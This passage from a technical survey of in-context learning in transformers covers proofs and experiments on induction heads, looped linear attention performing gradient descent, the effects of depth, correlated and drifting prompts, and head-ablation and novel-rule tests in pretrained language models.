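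Because the second layer is useful for both methods, learning the mixed method can help in-context learning to appear. Networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve were stuck on a long plateau, but they learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up with the mixed method. This layer might have helped only because it kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so the researchers also tried second layers from networks trained on data that only the mixed method could solve. These layers helped too if they were taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Layers taken later had become too specialised to help.

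The two methods still compete for the first layer. In-context learning appears first because the model learns it faster. The mixed method, which reaches a lower loss, then replaces it. If the mixed method has already fully formed, in-context learning never appears.

Matching is at a disadvantage partly because the query and the example are different drawings of the same character, so the comparison is inexact. When the researchers included the exact query image among the examples, in-context learning lasted to the end of training, both in the small network and in a 12-layer one. This remedy is narrower than adding classes or penalising memorisation, but it follows from an explanation of why the ability fades. None of these remedies is guaranteed to preserve the ability indefinitely in another network. Some networks, such as Reddy's two-layer one, didn't lose it in the first place.

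### Proofs for copying tasks

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that gradient descent can learn both steps of the circuit in a simplified two-layer transformer. Each token in the training sequences depends on a particular earlier position. These dependencies are the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities change. The gradient of the first layer's attention is largest at the positions that carry the most information about each token, so training finds the correct dependencies. If every token depends on the one just before it, the model learns an induction head. The proof assumes that the first attention layer is trained before the second, whereas ordinary training updates both at once.

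The proof in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) instead builds in the first step, so every position already contains a copy of the previous word. All word vectors are perpendicular. A sentence contains a trigger word q followed by an output word y and ends with q again, and the network must predict y.

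All the matrices are fixed except the key-query matrix, which has a single adjustable strength λ for each trigger word. With linear attention, the score of y is λ times the number of times it follows the trigger word q, and every other word scores zero. In a vocabulary of 60 words, if y follows q once and λ = 10, the network predicts y with 99.7% probability.

Normalised gradient descent trains λ with steps that don't shrink as the loss falls, and the loss converges to zero. Because λ depends on the trigger and not on the output word y, the trained network also works for output words that were never answers in training. This is a harder test than those of Chan and colleagues, who used new images but familiar labels.

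Real text also contains continuations that are predictable without recall. After "John gave a book to", the next word might be "Mary", if the context mentions her, or simply "the". Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on a task where a generic word replaced the correct word half the time. The network learned the generic word first and recall later. When the researchers removed its second feed-forward layer, the network gave the correct word with a probability of about 98%, so that layer had stored the generic answer.

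Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang extend their proof to this kind of noise for the case of one trigger word. They estimate the frequency of the generic word from the training sentences, use that estimate to set the feed-forward weights, and again train only λ. The network approaches the best possible loss and still generalises to unseen output words.

In their experiments, generalising to unseen output words depended on restricting the weights. They compared 13 versions of the network, using a vocabulary of 60 words with five triggers and four output words. Several versions with unrestricted weights also reached zero loss on the noiseless task, but none generalised. Removing the restriction on the key-query matrix alone was enough to prevent generalisation. With that matrix unrestricted, the network can probably learn to attend to the four familiar output words, which works in training but not for a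 new word. They also prove that, in one such case, gradient descent on the full matrix does not converge to the direction of their hand-built solution.

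## Tests in deeper models, less regular prompts and pretrained language models

Most of the proofs so far describe one attention layer that reads independent examples of a fixed task, and most of the experiments use networks trained on such prompts. Later work adds layers, uses examples that resemble one another or tasks that change within the prompt, and tests language models trained on ordinary text.

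### Several passes through one layer

A looped transformer passes its input through the same layer several times. With linear attention, this can produce several gradient steps, because each pass replaces the labels in the prompt with the errors that remain. In the worked example from the first section, with learning rate 1, the labels change as follows:

| | example 1 | example 2 | example 3 | prediction for the query |
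|--|--|--|--|--|
| start | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| after one pass | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| after two passes | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0 | 3.67 |

The scores of the three examples are still 3, 1 and 4, so the second pass adds (3·1 − 1·1 + 4·0)/3 = 0.67 to the prediction, just as a second gradient step would.

After L passes with the score matrix A, the part of w that the layer has not recovered is (I − AΛ̂)^L w. Suppose A is the inverse of the usual input covariance, and the inputs in one prompt have 20% more variance than usual in some direction. One pass then leaves an error of 20% in that direction, two passes leave 4%, and three leave 0.8%.

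In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved that training can find such a layer. They restricted the weights to a form that leaves the inputs unchanged and updates only the labels. For normally distributed inputs and noiseless linear tasks, the best A is then close to the inverse of the input covariance. Gradient flow approaches this solution if all input directions have equal variance.

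The theorem about the best A requires extremely long prompts, with about 655 million examples each for ten input dimensions and two passes. But in simulations with five dimensions, A came close to the predicted matrix even when prompts had fewer examples than dimensions.

The loss is also flatter near its minimum than it is for a single pass. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the squared length of the gradient is at least

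(1/16) · loss^((2L − 1)/L)

until the loss is close to its minimum. For one pass the exponent is 1, and the loss falls exponentially, as in the proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett. For two passes the exponent is 3/2, and the guaranteed time to reach a loss of ε grows as 1/√ε. Reaching a loss 100 times smaller therefore takes about 10 times as long.

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, point out that this guarantee doesn't show any benefit from looping, because it allows the loss to level off at order d^(5/2) L 4^L / √N, which is higher than the order d²/N that an ordinary single layer reaches. They prove a sharper bound that does show a benefit. With about log d passes and somewhat more than d examples in the prompt, gradient flow can bring the loss down to about (L² d log² d / N)^L.

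*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* gives a formula for how much additional passes reduce the error when many input dimensions have equal variance. For noiseless prompts with four examples per dimension, the error is 20% of the label variance after one pass and 7.2% after two, and it approaches zero with more passes. One pass is enough for very long prompts if the input covariance never changes.

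Looping makes the model more accurate under a mild covariance shift and less accurate under a severe one. If prompts are long and the test inputs have 1.5 times the training variance in every direction, the error is 25% of the label variance after one pass, 6.3% after two and 0.1% after five. At four times the training variance, the error is 9 times the label variance after one pass, as found earlier for one layer, and 81 times after two. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the trained layer tolerates a shift if the variance in every direction stays above zero and below twice its training value.

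In their experiments, layers trained with two or five passes kept improving with more passes at test time. But *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies a related model on graph problems and finds that extra passes may help only up to a certain number.

A one-layer model can also take several gradient steps by writing its current estimate of w into the prompt and reading the prompt again, a form of chain of thought. Huang, Wang and Lee prove that gradient flow learns this procedure from a structured start, in time of order log d + log(1/ε). The trained model recovers w almost exactly in about log d written steps. But training supplies the correct result of every step, as in the earlier proofs with intermediate targets.

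### Layers with different weights

Each layer in an ordinary transformer has its own weights. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* analyses such a model on prompts whose inputs have the same set of variances from prompt to prompt, but along randomly rotated directions. As with one layer, no fixed matrix suits every prompt, so the model learns plain gradient descent with a single learning rate. If all the layers' matrices start at zero, they receive identical gradients and stay equal, so the model behaves exactly like a looped one.

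In this setting, adding layers reduces the error that remains even with unlimited examples. Softmax networks trained with the Adam optimiser also improved with depth. The proof assumes that the layers start with equal weights, so it doesn't explain how layers with different random starting weights divide the computation.

*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many layers a transformer needs when the input variances can differ by a factor of up to κ. If attention updates only the labels and leaves the inputs unchanged, a network with fewer than about √κ layers fails badly on some prompts. Without this restriction, the minimum is of order log κ. For κ = 10,000, these minimums are about 100 and 9 layers, ignoring constant factors.

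The paper shows that suitable weights exist at both depths. The √κ construction uses Chebyshev iteration, a faster method related to gradient descent, and the log κ construction uses Newton's method. Neither result shows that training would find those weights. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) also addresses what is possible, showing that looped linear attention can carry out many gradient steps with a reasonable number of examples if the input variances are not too unequal.

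Giving each layer its own weights can also make a network fragile when the input variance changes. Suppose the input is a single number whose variance is either 1 or 4 in training, and prompts are very long. With two layers that have factors 1 and ¼, the prediction error as a fraction of the correct label is (1 − λ)(1 − λ/4) for inputs of variance λ. This is zero for both training variances, but the prediction is off by 56% of the label when λ = 2.5. A looped layer has to use the same factor twice. With a factor of 0.4, its error is 36% for both training variances and smaller for every variance between them.

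Gatmiry and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. For some training distributions, a network with separate weights can reach zero training loss and still make large errors after a distribution shift that is exponentially small in the number of layers. The best looped network avoids these errors if training includes enough prompts with high input variance.

### Examples that resemble one another

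Nearly all the theorems assume that the examples in a prompt are independent. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, calculated what happens in linear attention when each input resembles the ones near it. If the query is independent of the examples, N correlated examples are worth only

N_eff = N (1 + σ²) / (k₂ + σ²)

independent ones, where σ² is the noise variance as a share of the label variance. To find k₂, take one example, square its correlation with every example in the prompt (including itself) and add up the squares, then average the totals over all examples. Independent examples give k₂ = 1. If every input appears exactly twice, k₂ = 2, and without noise the prompt is worth half its length.

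In their experiments, the correlation between two inputs was exp(−distance/ξ), where ξ sets how far the correlation extends. For ξ = 2, the correlation is 0.61 between neighbours and 0.22 between inputs three places apart. With 128 examples and σ² = 0.01, k₂ is about 2.15, so the prompt is equivalent to about 60 independent examples. For 32 input dimensions and unlimited training data, Lu and colleagues' formula then gives an error of about 36% of the label variance, compared with 21% for 128 independent examples.

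The calculation assumes that the number of dimensions is large and that correlations extend over only a small part of the prompt. The same formula described softmax networks well in experiments.

If the query also resembles the most recent examples, the error falls instead. The drop was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention. Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax can give more weight to the most informative examples, whereas linear attention compresses all the examples into simple averages. Formulas based on linear attention may therefore underestimate how much softmax networks gain from the order of real data.

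### Tasks that drift within a prompt

Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, let the task vector change a little from one example to the next:

wᵢ = γ wᵢ₋₁ + random noise

Plain linear attention gives old and new examples equal weight, although the old ones follow an outdated rule. Gated linear attention multiplies an example's contribution by a factor λ, which is at most 1, for every position between it and the output. Qin and colleagues prove that gradient flow finds the best matrices for a given λ if it begins from the same kind of structured start that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett used. The proof treats λ as a fixed number that the researcher chooses, whereas practical gated models learn a separate gate for each token.

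Take γ = 0.95, ten input dimensions of equal variance and 100 examples, with just enough noise to keep the average size of w constant. The error at the end of training is:

| λ | error, share of label variance |
|--|--|
| 1 (plain linear attention) | 92% |
| 0.95 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 66% |
| 0.8 | 69% |

Plain linear attention would have an error of only about 10% if the task did not drift. On a drifting task, longer prompts increase its error, which is 99% at 1,000 examples. The best λ balances the error from outdated examples against the noise from averaging over few examples, and it need not equal γ.

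Qin and colleagues also replaced the softmax attention in GPT-2 with linear or gated linear attention and fine-tuned both versions to classify the sentiment of film reviews from examples in the prompt. The gated version with λ = 0.9 was clearly more accurate. They attribute this to changing patterns in real data, but the meaning of "positive" and "negative" stays the same throughout these prompts. The gain shows that gating can help a language model, but it isn't good evidence that the model was adapting to a drifting task.

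### Why ordinary text is different

In the theorems' prompts, every column holds one example, all the examples share a task, and the loss usually depends only on the prediction of the query's label. The text used to pretrain language models is less regular. A web page might explain a recipe, list the ingredients with their quantities and end with readers' comments, without marking where one task ends and another begins, or which words are inputs and which are labels. A language model's training loss also depends on the prediction of every next word.

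Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed how in-context learning could arise from such text. A hidden property of a document, such as its topic, influences all its words. To predict the later words well, a model must infer this property from the earlier ones. When a prompt contains several solved examples, the same ability lets the model infer what they have in common.

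To test this, they trained models on a small artificial dataset of coherent documents. Both transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) learned in context, although the recurrent networks in Chan and colleagues' image experiments never did. Predictions also depended on the order of the examples, and a prompt without examples sometimes worked better than one with several. A single layer of ungated linear attention can't reproduce the effect of order, because it only averages over the examples.

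This account doesn't require the training data to be divided into separate tasks, but it mainly explains how a model recognises patterns it has already learned. Finding out how much pretrained language models can do beyond that requires testing them.

### Removing copying heads from language models

Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing induction heads from small models reduced this difference. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and measured how well the model could still complete repeated sequences. It then compared this with removing each of 24 random heads. The loss of copying ability was 9.6 standard deviations larger than for random heads in OPT-125M and 4.3 in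 Pythia-160M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. In Pythia-70M, removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did more damage than removing the head.

Completing a repeated sequence and solving a task from examples are different abilities. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested both in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task as a whole, much like the task vector that Gibson and colleagues found in small networks.

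To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted this average while the model read prompts with shuffled labels, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The top 2% of heads on this measure barely overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads, and in 7 of the 12 models they didn't overlap.

In their main test, Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads and measured its accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but many induction heads also scored fairly high as function vector heads. When they left the top function vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector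 heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. So the two groups of studies disagree mainly because they measure different abilities. Model size matters too, since both types of head were about equally important for few-shot accuracy in the smallest model.

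Copying heads may still help a model learn to use examples. During training, many function vector heads first behaved like induction heads, and the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps function vector heads develop.

Copying is also hard to prevent altogether. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes attempts to do so during training. When the researchers reset the weights of induction heads, the model developed more of them than it would have otherwise. When they penalised the usual attention pattern, some models learned to copy by attending to neighbouring positions instead. Removing heads that show the usual pattern may therefore leave other ways of copying in place.

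### Do language models perform gradient descent?

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. In linear attention, an example with key k and value v contributes v(k·q) to the output for a query q. Adding the matrix vkᵀ to a linear layer's weights would change its output for q by the same amount, and a gradient step on such a layer also adds matrices of this form. Dai and colleagues compared GPT models given examples in the prompt with the same models fine-tuned on those examples, and found similar behaviour on several measures.

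This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two methods that learn from the same examples will often make similar predictions even if they work differently inside. The warning from Dherin and colleagues also applies here, since the algebra doesn't show that the updates reduce a recognisable loss.

Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on natural text. They used three performance measures and varied the datasets, the models and the number of examples. The relationship between in-context learning and gradient descent was inconsistent, and the two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between the two "remains an open hypothesis".

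### New rules or familiar tasks

Changing the labels in a prompt can test whether a language model learns a rule from the examples. Suppose positive film reviews are labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". A model that learns the new rule will swap the labels, while one that only recognises the task will give the usual labels and score below chance by the prompt's rule. Labels can also be assigned at random. If this barely lowers the model's accuracy, the model can't be learning the rule from the pairs, although it may still use the examples to identify the topic or the possible answers.

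Min and colleagues found in 2022 that language models could infer the task even when the examples had random labels, as Gatmiry and colleagues recount in their paper on depth. Yin and Steinhardt's function vectors also support the view that models recognize tasks they have already learned. A function vector is a single averaged signal that can make the correct answer more likely even when the labels in the prompt are shuffled, so the model's weights must already contain much of what the task requires.

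In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided familiar tasks by inventing a new rule for every prompt. In one prompt, the ending "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt includes the example "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must give the form of "big many wug". No example shows "big" and "many" together, so the model has to combine two definitions to get the correct answer, "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending of the closest example will rank "wug-or-um" higher.

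Of 17 language models, eight clearly preferred the correct answer, six preferred the copied one, and three were in between. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B applied the rule. So some pretrained models, but not all, can apply a rule they could not have stored during training.

The researchers also followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. At each stage, they blocked its attention to particular words in the prompt and measured how much its preference between the two answers changed. Early on, the ending in the closest example had the most influence. Between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens, the requested word ("many") became more influential. But the model didn't choose among four answers with better-than-chance accuracy until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it didn't begin to produce the correct form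 without options until about 3.6 trillion.

During further training of a model with 360 million parameters, a penalty nearly eliminated ten copying heads' attention to the misleading ending, but the model still never produced the correct form. A larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, wasn't helped by a billion extra tokens of natural text containing definitions, but it was helped by artificial documents in which definitions of endings were followed by prompts to produce them.

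Yang, Guo and colleagues rewrote real documents as exercises that define a label and then use it, and fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on them. On three unseen classification datasets with invented or swapped labels, this model was more accurate than one fine-tuned on the original documents. However, the exercises did not improve its performance on the word endings, so learning to follow new label meanings did not give it a general ability to apply new rules.
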